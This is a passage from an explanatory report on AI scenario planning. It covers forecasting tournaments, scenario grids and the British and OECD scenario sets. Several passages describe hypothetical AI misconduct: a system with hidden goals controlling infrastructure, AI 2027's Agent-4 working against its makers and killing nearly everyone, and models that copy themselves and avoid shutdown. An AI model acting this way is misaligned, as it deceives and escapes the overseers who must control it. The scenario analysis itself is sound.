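| Pessimist | 30% | 60% | 10% | 25% |

Either answer would cut the gap between the advisers from 35 points to 15. It would also settle the decision, because both advisers would end up on the same side of 37.5 per cent, the level above which lending makes sense. But the answer won't arrive until 2030, so a government that must decide in 2027 needs a scenario for each possibility. If both advisers had ended up above 37.5 per cent under either answer, the government could have lent the money without resolving their disagreement.

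### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Real disputes about AI have proved much harder to narrow. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast the dangers from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants deliberated in four stages over four months and had incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

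*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the institute's follow-up study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with the median superforecaster's 0.38 per cent. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the short run.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI benchmarks:

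| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. They had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

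Given these results, a planner could reasonably trust the experts more on the pace of AI progress without also adopting their greater fear of extinction. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, and both were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. That comparison pools AI with unrelated subjects, so it is a weak test of who understands AI.

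Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median was not clearly more accurate than the extrapolation. A planner who collects expert opinions on AI should therefore compare them with the trend line.

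### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Critics of the tournament suspected that participants had not engaged with each other enough, or that nobody had made a good case for AI risk. The institute tested both explanations with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents, usually with a neutral moderator, try to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

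Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the organisers expected each to give a risk above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the groups doesn't show how much people disagree in general.

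For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants debated in an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks. On each call, each person summarised the other's position, and then the two looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. AI could kill most of humanity without meeting this definition, but when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60 per cent of people within five years, the medians were still 32 per cent and 1 per cent.

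| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The debate accounts for only part of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited how governments and the public had responded to AI since the release of GPT-4, just before the study began.

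Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. The sceptics knew that their opponents saw rapid progress, no solution yet to the problem of controlling AI, and commercial pressure to be careless. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that a good summary may not show deep understanding.

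Such small movement is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars about their own adversarial collaborations. About 34 per cent reported that somebody had updated their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Many in the last group thought they had learned when each side's theory holds.

### How much the cruxes explained

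The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which will have answers by 2030. For each event, participants estimated its probability, q, and the chance of catastrophe if it happened, p₁. The chance of catastrophe if it did not happen, p₀, then follows from their overall estimate, p:

p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀

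Rosenberg and colleagues measured how informative a participant would find each answer. Their published examples fit a standard formula, in which H measures uncertainty and is largest when p is one half:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)]

Suppose somebody puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and the chance that AI will show a dangerous ability by 2030 at 35 per cent. If AI shows that ability, their estimate of the risk rises to 28 per cent, and if it doesn't, their estimate falls to 15.7 per cent. Learning the answer would remove only about 2 per cent of their uncertainty, but this was still one of the better questions for the concerned group. For each participant's most informative question, Rosenberg and colleagues found a median reduction in uncertainty of 5.3 per cent for the concerned group and 9.5 per cent for the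 sceptics.

They also calculated how much the answer to each question would reduce the disagreement between opponents. The question that would reduce it most was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median concerned participant put the probability of this at 25 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 1 per cent.

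The median pair of opponents put the probability of catastrophe at 22.9 per cent and 0.2 per cent, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found these abilities, the gap would widen to 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic barely would. If it did not, the gap would narrow to 19.2 points. The pair's combined probability of a positive finding was 22 per cent, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, only 1 point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 5.35 per cent, or about 1.2 points.

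Each question they tried therefore left most of the disagreement in place. They did not ask how people would respond to several surprises at once, and better questions may exist. Probability theory also limits how much the sceptics could expect to learn. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently give more than a 10 per cent chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 1 per cent.

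Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Concerned participants would become much less worried if prominent researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI act as people intend, halved their estimates of the risk. Most sceptics would ignore this, so learning the answer would probably drive the groups further apart. A planner should look for cruxes that rest on evidence both sides accept, since neither side trusts the other's authorities.

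### Agreement over longer horizons

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned. They also gave similar chances that within 1,000 years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy.

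| When severe harm from AI first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The columns do not add up to 100 per cent because each figure is a separate median. Most of the remaining disagreement is about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve slowly and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. The two groups differ most over the period before 2100, so their agreement about the next 1,000 years is of little use to a ministry planning for the next 20.

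Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the dispute to beliefs that have little to do with AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. A new benchmark result is unlikely to change either starting point.

### What two rival groups of authors agree on

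The authors of *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* found the opposite pattern, agreeing about the next few years and disagreeing about what follows. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both groups spent two days looking for strong near-term disagreements and, to their surprise, failed. In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, set out 11 points of agreement, which the magazine Asterisk published:

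- AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply.
- Strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade.
- AI will probably soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks.
- AI may still fail at everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029, and strong AGI will probably not arrive before that year.
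- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
- Nobody has solved alignment.
- Current AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems.
- Developers should be transparent about safety, and independent auditors should check their systems.
- Governments need the expertise to follow the industry.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good.
- A secret, rapid increase in AI capabilities would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

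Some of this agreement is weak. The *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, so they only just accepted that it would probably not arrive before 2029. Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Both groups also agreed that AI would not be discovering new science independently by early 2029. That forecast may prove too cautious, at least for mathematics, given the computer-checked proof from 2026 that Williams describes.

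The main remaining question is whether AI that automates AI research would then improve very quickly, as *AI 2027* predicts, or be slowed by the need to learn from real-world use. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side, also disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without solving alignment. A planner can therefore use one account of the next two or three years for both views and have the scenarios diverge after that. The policy proposals are also useful, because the authors support them whichever view is right.

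### The missing question about returns

None of these exercises asked whether investors will earn a good return on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* came closest with a question about whether annual corporate investment in AI would fall to a quarter of its 2021 level or less by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 12 per cent chance and the median sceptic 5 per cent. The organisers wanted to know how a fall in investment would affect the risk of catastrophe. The answers don't show what returns participants expected, because companies can keep investing for years without earning their money back. In the January debate with Burry, McKenzie asked about returns and collected cruxes, but he asked for headlines rather than probabilities before and after the discussion.

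An exercise on returns might narrow the disagreement more, because companies publish accounts every quarter and much of the evidence will arrive by 2030. It should ask about capability and returns together. Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in any year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43 per cent chance and the median sceptic 2 per cent. Participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the chance of catastrophe. Ten thought it would increase the chance, eight thought it would reduce it and four thought it would make no difference.

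Investors could disagree about fast capability growth in the same way, since it might create huge profits or let competitors destroy them. Suppose one investor thinks fast growth is 80 per cent likely and puts the chance of good returns at 40 per cent if growth is fast and 60 per cent if it is slow. Another thinks fast growth is 20 per cent likely and puts the chance of good returns at 80 per cent if growth is fast and 35 per cent if it is slow. Both put the overall chance of good returns at 44 per cent, so a planner who asked only about returns would think they agreed. If capability then grew fast, one would put the chance of good returns at 40 per cent and the other at 80 per cent.

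## Choosing the uncertainties and building the set of scenarios

To build a set of scenarios, planners decide which uncertainties should separate one future from another, then choose which combinations to describe. Most of the work is leaving things out. Six uncertainties that can each take five values give 15,625 combinations, but a workshop normally produces three to five narratives, according to Abdelwahed and colleagues. Published sets on AI are about that size. The World Economic Forum has four scenarios, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five in July 2025.

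### Fixing the decision and ranking the drivers

The decision and its date come first because they determine which uncertainties matter. The regional government in the earlier example has to make a narrow decision about whether to lend to a data-centre developer in 2027. The Government Office for Science had a much broader purpose for its 2026 scenarios, which was to give every department a common baseline. It therefore avoided detailed assumptions about particular sectors and told policy teams to work out what each scenario would mean for their own area.

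The Office's scenarios end in 2030, as do those in *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026). Snyder wrote for business leaders in November 2026, after six months of AI news that he thought pointed in very different directions. A date little more than three years away suits a company's next plan, but a loan that depends on income up to 2032 needs longer scenarios. The Office adds a short outlook to 2040 to each scenario, but warns that outcomes become much more uncertain over that period.

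The next step is to list everything that could change the outcome. The region's list might include the pace of AI progress, how quickly firms adopt AI, what they pay for computing power, how long chips stay useful, interest rates, the date of the grid connection and how many people the site will employ.

The planner then ranks these drivers by importance and uncertainty. The planner can estimate a driver's importance by moving it alone from its low value to its high value and seeing what changes. In the earlier calculations for the four big cloud companies, cutting the life of the chips from five years to three raised the revenue the companies needed by about half, while raising their cash margin from 50 to 70 per cent lowered it by less than a third. Chip life therefore ranks above cash margin in importance.

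The critical uncertainties are the drivers that are both important and uncertain, and the scenarios will differ in how these turn out. If the developer has a firm contract for its grid connection, the connection date matters but is hardly in doubt, so it stays the same in every scenario, like the predetermined elements that Wack looked for at Shell. The number of employees barely affects repayment, so the planner can leave it out.

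### The four-cell grid

Each critical uncertainty needs extreme values that are far enough apart to matter but still plausible by the chosen date. In the region's grid, capability growth is fast if AI can automate most of a remote office worker's tasks by the end of 2030, and slow if skilled people still have to take over open-ended work. Both descriptions are adapted from the Government Office for Science's scenarios. Returns are good, as the region defined them earlier, if the owners of data centres that open in 2027 earn at least 10 per cent a year up to the end of 2032.

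| | Good returns | Poor returns |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capability growth | **Boom:** AI takes over much office work, and demand for computing power outruns the supply of data centres. | **Glut:** AI takes over much office work, but price wars and better chips leave the owners of the 2027 data centres with too little income. |
| Slow capability growth | **Steady Trade:** Customers keep paying for the systems they have, and owners use their chips for longer because they have less reason to replace them. | **Bust:** Customers stop buying more, lenders withdraw and some data centres stand idle. |

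Each cell needs a believable cause, and all four have one. If fast growth always brought good returns and slow growth always brought poor ones, two cells would be empty and the second axis would add nothing. Returns are a slightly awkward axis because they result from other drivers, such as demand, prices and chip life. The region keeps them because its loan depends on them directly, and because anyone filling in the Glut cell has to explain how the technology could succeed while its owners lose money.

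The grid also shows the disagreement between the two investors who both gave good returns a 44 per cent chance. The one who expects fast growth puts 48 per cent on Glut, while the one who expects slow growth puts 52 per cent on Bust.

With only two axes, however, the region's grid does not cover whether AI systems are safe, who controls them or what happens to jobs. A planner can add such details when writing up a cell, but the method includes no check that they fit together.

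### Testing combinations pair by pair

General morphological analysis can handle more uncertainties. Planners make a table with one column for each uncertainty and list its possible values underneath. A combination takes one value from every column. The planners then check whether each pair of values could be true at once, and strike out every combination that contains an impossible pair.

Suppose the region uses four uncertainties with two values each: capability growth (fast or slow), demand for computing power (strong or weak), suppliers of AI models (few or many) and returns (good or poor). That gives 16 combinations. If the planners decide that weak demand rules out good returns, they strike out four. If they also decide that price wars among many suppliers would rule out good returns, they strike out two more and keep ten.

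The second decision is open to challenge. Data-centre owners can rent to any supplier, so a price war among model makers might increase the use of AI and fill the data centres. In that case, a single wrong entry would have removed two possible futures, although a critic can see the entry and dispute it.

The Government Office for Science used this method, together with expert workshops, to produce its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). It consulted more than 70 experts in 2023 and settled on five critical uncertainties: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. Two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. Officials tested each outcome against every other and eliminated the implausible or incoherent combinations, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five scenarios they considered most diverse and informative.

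Pairwise testing saves little effort in a table this small. Five uncertainties form 10 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, so there are 40 entries to judge, more than the 32 full combinations. Pairwise testing saves effort in larger tables. Six uncertainties on a five-point scale give 15,625 full combinations but only 375 pairs of values.

Pairwise tests can also miss contradictions that involve three uncertainties. Consider these statements about the next few years:

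- AI companies halve their spending on computing power.
- They keep using ten times more computing power for each new generation of models.
- The price of computing power does not fall.

Any two of these could be true together, but all three could not hold for long, so somebody still has to read each surviving combination as a whole.

Voting has a different weakness. Experts who each vote for the most striking individual scenarios could end up with five that resemble one another. The officials also deliberately left out any largely benign scenario, because they were describing a world without new British policies, and most of the experts thought policies would be needed to control the risks and secure the benefits. A reader who took the five as a fair sample of possible futures would be too pessimistic.

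### Britain's five scenarios for 2030

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set of five scenarios and added job displacement as a sixth uncertainty. It scored each scenario on each uncertainty from 1, the lowest outcome it considered plausible for 2030, to 5, the highest. A high score for access means that many companies and countries compete and that the best systems are affordable.

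| | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

- In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power, suitable data and better designs. Firms adopt AI at about the pace at which they once adopted electricity.
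- In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, almost catch up with the best private ones. Businesses get cheap AI, and so do criminals and hostile states.
- In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work. Unemployment stays stable.
- In Transformation Economy, AI is just as capable, but firms use it to replace staff. Two American companies take nearly the whole market, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs.
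- In Take-Off, automated AI research leads to systems that outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The leading system has developed hidden goals and controls critical infrastructure, and an arms race between the United States and China leads people to dismiss the warnings.

The set's greatest strength is that two pairs of scenarios share a capability score. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy start from the same technology, but employment is stable in one and unemployment is at recession levels in the other. A minister who reads both can see that even a perfect forecast of AI progress would not be enough to predict what happens to jobs.

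### Five tests of a good set

A scenario is plausible if it could happen, even if it is unlikely. Readers can judge plausibility more easily when planners give their reasons. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), lists arguments for and against each of its four scenarios. One argument for a stall in AI progress is that gains in reasoning may not spread far beyond mathematics and coding, while one against it is that researchers will probably find at least some better algorithms by 2030.

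A scenario can depart from the usual pattern and still be internally consistent if the departure has a stated cause. The Government Office for Science expects secure AI to spread further than insecure AI, because people trust it more. Yet its Slow Burn scenario combines high security with the lowest adoption, because public opposition and worries about legal liability hold firms back. In Take-Off, security is lowest but adoption is high, because governments and companies fear falling behind if they don't adopt unsafe systems.

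Which scenarios are relevant depends on who is using them. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the British scenarios, it assumed high AI capability because it wanted to know how the health system would deploy and govern AI and who would capture the value. It kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This let officials examine these questions more closely, but it removed the two scenarios in which AI progress slows. A hospital plan that relies on AI to make up for a staff shortage might fail in those scenarios.

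A scenario is challenging when it contradicts what its audience already expects, so the same scenario can challenge one group and reassure another. Take-Off would surprise few people at an AI laboratory, and Bust would hardly surprise the fund managers in Bank of America's November survey. Steady Trade might be more useful to both, because neither the laboratory leaders nor the worried investors talk much about slow progress that still makes money.

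The fifth test, that the scenarios differ in structure, applies to the set as a whole. A rough check is to add up the differences between two scenarios' scores, which can total at most 24 on the British scales. Slow Burn and Take-Off are 17 points apart. The smallest gap in the set is 8 points, between Transformation Economy and Take-Off. These two still differ in structure because people keep control of AI in one and lose it in the other. But a planner who had time for only four scenarios and did not care about loss of control could merge them.

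### Generating scenarios by computer

Abdelwahed and colleagues say that workshops consider few factors, are prone to the biases of the experts who run them, and cannot be repeated every time conditions change. They wrote a program called Polyscene to address these problems. An analyst lists the facts of the starting situation and the events that could happen, including what each event requires and what it changes. The program strings events together, up to a fixed number, and returns one scenario for each different outcome it can reach. It does not rank outcomes by likelihood, so it does not favour familiar futures over strange ones.

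Polyscene checks whole sequences of events, whereas morphological analysis only produces end states. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's oil scenarios, in which a united cartel can impose an embargo and can also split. Each event is possible by itself, but if the cartel splits after imposing the embargo, the embargo remains in the model with nobody coordinating it. A rule that an embargo always requires a united cartel excludes every sequence containing this contradiction.

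Polyscene was tested on relations between six countries, using records up to 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible combinations of wars. With at most five events, Polyscene produced eight outcomes, and five of the pairs were at war in at least one of them. The set included all three wars that broke out among these countries by the start of 2026.

If each of the three wars involved one pair of countries, five pairs chosen at random would have included all three about 2 per cent of the time. But anyone who followed the news in 2021 could have done better than random, because hostile countries are easy to identify. Abdelwahed and colleagues also published in 2026, so hindsight may have influenced their choice of countries and events. In a second test, on shipping routes, the program found both the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the diversion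 of container ships from the Red Sea in late 2023. It missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

To apply a program like this to AI, the analyst would have to write a rule for what happens once AI can do most AI research, and people disagree about that. The program would produce takeoff scenarios under a rule that progress then speeds up, but not under a rule that computing power remains the bottleneck. Running it under both rules would not settle the disagreement, but it would show which outcomes depend on the choice of rule.

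### The OECD's single axis

Hobbs and colleagues vary only the pace of AI progress. They interviewed nine experts, reviewed the research available up to October 2025 and extended past trends to mid-2030. One of their measures is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete at least half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need.

| Scenario | Assumed trend in task length | Software task AI can complete in 2030 |
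|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Stops at twice the 2025 level | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30 per cent longer | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Doubles at the current rate | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10 per cent faster | More than a month |

This set covers a wider range of capability than the British one. In the least advanced scenario, AI in 2030 is much like AI in 2025. In the most advanced, it matches people on every cognitive ability, though not yet in physical work. Each scenario has two variants with an uneven mix of abilities. In Forgetful AI, for example, systems reason well but cannot retain what they learn on the job. One variant of Progress Accelerates reaches superintelligence, which surpasses the most capable people at most or all tasks.

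A single axis is easy to explain and suits a reader who only wants to know what AI might be able to do. It is less useful for most decisions because none of the four scenarios or eight variants is about who owns AI, who profits from it or who loses a job. Hobbs and colleagues mention that fast technical progress could coincide with slow public adoption, but they don't write a scenario about it.

The bottom scenario, Progress Stalls, also went out of date quickly. The Government Office for Science reports that by February 2026, the month the paper appeared, METR had measured a 12-hour task length for the best models. That is three times the level AI reaches by 2030 in the scenario. A planner can keep the idea by redefining the scenario as a halt at whatever level AI has reached at the time of writing.

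The British and OECD scenario sets are not independent. The Office thanks Hobbs among its outside experts, and the two sets describe some levels of capability in almost the same words. Their similarities are therefore weak evidence that either set covers the right futures.

### Fast progress with heavy losses

In the region's grid, the British scenarios fall along a diagonal from Boom to Bust. The Government Office for Science includes a 2028 market correction in both of its slow scenarios. In Slow Burn, credit and business investment contract and many start-ups collapse. In Open Frontier, businesses switch to cheap open-weight models, so the companies that develop the leading private models lose value and a wider correction follows.

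The three faster scenarios contain no such correction:

- In Augmented Growth the economy booms, and demand for AI exceeds the capacity of data centres.
- In Transformation Economy some of the leading developers' rivals collapse, along with many software companies and other intermediaries. Their investors lose heavily, but the two winners take nearly the whole market, and demand for computing power grows quickly. Somebody who had invested across the industry, or in data centres, could do very well.
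- In Take-Off, owners of assets receive a growing share of national income while investment booms.

No British scenario therefore combines fast capability growth with heavy losses for AI investors as a group. No OECD scenario does either, and Hobbs and colleagues treat a fall in investment only as a possible cause of slow progress. Neither set includes Steady Trade, though Slow Burn comes close by 2030, when the market has mostly recovered and developers focus on selling products based on existing models. If the region tested its loan only against these scenarios, it would conclude that the loan was safe as long as AI kept improving.

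The Office's own evidence suggests that Glut is possible. In Open Frontier, cheap competition starts the correction, and the same thing could happen with more capable models. The Office suggests that slower progress might help open-weight models catch up, but it also reports that the gap has narrowed to around three months during rapid progress. One of its 2023 scenarios, Unpredictable Advanced AI, had the top score for both capability and access. The Office also accepts that an economic downturn would not remove AI's potential to transform society.

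Cheap models would hurt the companies that develop AI more directly than the owners of data centres, who could gain if low prices led people to use AI much more. The region's borrower would lose money only if something else also happened, such as customers switching to models that need less computing power, as they do in Open Frontier, or companies building too many data centres. Government control could also cause losses for shareholders. In Take-Off, the scenario with the fastest progress, the leading American companies become part of a public-private partnership, and investors could still lose money if the state also capped the companies' profits.

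The gap may partly reflect who took part. The outside experts the Office names came from universities, think tanks, AI companies and an engineering consultancy, but none came from an investment firm. The Office intends its scenarios as a baseline for the whole government. The gap matters little to an official who plans retraining schemes, but more to the Treasury, which has to forecast tax revenue from AI companies.

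### Whether sceptics would recognise their views

Slow Burn reflects part of the argument made by sceptics about the technology. The Government Office for Science suggests that in this scenario AI would need fundamentally new designs to advance much further, which is close to LeCun's position. Sceptics might object to how much AI advances before reaching that point. Even the lowest capability score means systems "substantially more capable" than those of June 2026. By 2030 these systems write nearly all code, outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, and handle well-defined tasks as well as a competent human assistant.

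This floor is a defensible judgement about what is likely, because AI was still improving quickly in late 2026. It is less suitable for a stress test, because a company whose plan depends on better AI needs to know what would happen if the improvement stopped next year, and no British scenario covers that.

People who accept fast technical progress but expect slow adoption, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, have more reason to complain, because every British scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. The Office admits that it generally assumed more capable AI would spread further, and that laws, culture or limited access could keep adoption low even if capability were high. It did not write that scenario, although slow adoption is one of the simplest routes to Glut. The models would improve, but customers would take so long to reorganise their work that the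 data centres of 2027 would never earn enough.

Slow Burn includes market corrections that Burry would recognise, but the start-ups collapse while the large technology companies, which are the subject of his argument, prove resilient. Britain also avoids a recession. A planner who wanted to include Burry's view could start from Augmented Growth, reduce adoption from 4 to 2 and assume that the cloud companies' new data centres are half empty.

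## Writing the narratives and checking them with numbers

A cell in a grid describes where the world ends up, but the planner still has to explain how it gets there. Planners usually do this by writing a dated chain of events in which each step causes the next and someone has a reason to take each one. They can then check whether the dates and numbers are consistent.

### From a cell to a dated chain

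In the regional government's Glut scenario, AI improves quickly but the owners of the 2027 data centres earn too little. A first draft of the chain might look like this:

- 2027: The developer opens its data centre, built partly with the region's loan, and a cloud company rents all of it.
- 2028: AI becomes able to do most of a remote office worker's tasks, but firms need years to reorganise around it.
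- 2029: Open-weight models catch up with the best private ones, and AI developers cut their prices.
- 2030: New chips do the same work with a third of the electricity, so the cloud company moves to a newer site.
- 2031: The developer stops repaying the region.

Putting dates on the steps shows that the tenant leaves too early. Burry said cloud companies could leave their contracts every four or five years, so a tenant that signed in 2027 could not leave before 2031. The writer has to either delay the departure, which gives the developer at least another year of rent, or explain how the tenant gets out early, perhaps by going bankrupt. The region could also ask to see the contract before it lends.

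The draft also leaves out how much more computing customers will want once prices fall. Suppose every chip is busy in 2028, and by 2030 demand has doubled while capacity has tripled. A third of the capacity then stands idle, probably the oldest and least efficient part. If demand also tripled, no capacity would be idle, and the narrative's chain of events would fail at this step. The writer therefore needs to explain why demand would grow more slowly than capacity. One reason may be that customers are slow to reorganise.

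### What detail costs

Adding detail makes a story less likely, as the earlier ten-step example showed. If each step is 80 per cent likely given the ones before, instead of 90 per cent, the probability of the whole chain falls to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A planner could therefore feel fairly confident about every step of a story that is unlikely to happen.

This low figure applies only to that exact chain, but the region would lose its money whatever caused the default. Default can be fairly probable even if each chain leading to it is improbable. If three other chains also ended in default, each with a 10 per cent chance, and no two of the four could happen together, the chance of default would be about 41 per cent.

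Readers tend to make the opposite mistake and find a detailed story more believable than a bare statement of its outcome. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their subjects were 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations.

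The second event includes the first, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the second group's average estimate was 0.47 per cent, and the first group's was 0.14 per cent. The forecasters made the same error with oil. They gave a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption a 0.22 per cent chance, but gave a steep price rise followed by that fall a 0.36 per cent chance.

Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine. A scenario writer has to supply such reasons, so a well-made chain of events will usually feel more likely than it is. One precaution is to ask readers to estimate the probability of the final outcome before they see the story.

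### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would affect the next decade more than the Industrial Revolution affected its own time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a similar forecast in 2021. The team says the earlier forecast got many things wrong but correctly predicted, more than a year before ChatGPT, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

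The *AI 2027* team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until it reached an ending. It then discarded the draft and started again. According to a teaching walkthrough of *AI 2027*, the team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises (war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems) and received comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo told the writer Jasmine Sun that the blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

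Five supplements published with the story cover computing power, when AI would match the best programmers, the speed of takeoff, the goals AI systems might develop and the security of the laboratories. The story's central mechanism is a multiplier on the pace of research. At OpenBrain, an invented American company, AI makes algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, three times as fast in January 2027 and four times as fast that March. By September, a system called Agent-4 makes a year's progress every week.

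In October 2027 someone leaks evidence that Agent-4 is working against its makers, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending the committee keeps using it because it fears China, and by 2030 AI has killed nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending the committee restricts Agent-4 and builds systems that people can understand better. Humanity survives and prospers, though a small group holds enormous power. The authors wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful story from similar premises. The committee's vote is the kind of decision point Kahn looked for.

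Critics have called *AI 2027* science fiction. Inference Magazine's review recommends reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to persuade. Kokotajlo replied to Sun that most fiction aims to entertain or prove a point, while he was trying to predict. That distinguishes the scenario from most fiction by intention, but the story can still persuade readers for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

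The title drew another objection, because Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved to 2028 by the time of publication and some co-authors expected it later. They answered that 2027 was close to the most likely year. The most likely year can come before the median when a few very late dates remain possible, but many readers will have missed the difference.

A physicist who blogs as titotal attacked the timeline model in June 2025. One version of it assumed that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The OECD's Progress Accelerates scenario uses the same rule. If the first doubling takes *d* months, the time for *n* doublings is:

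T(n) = 10d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

| | Steady six-month doublings | First doubling takes six months, each later one 10 per cent less |
|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings (about 1,000 times longer tasks) | 60 months | 39 months |
| 20 doublings (about 1 million times longer tasks) | 120 months | 53 months |
| Unlimited doublings | Never | 60 months |

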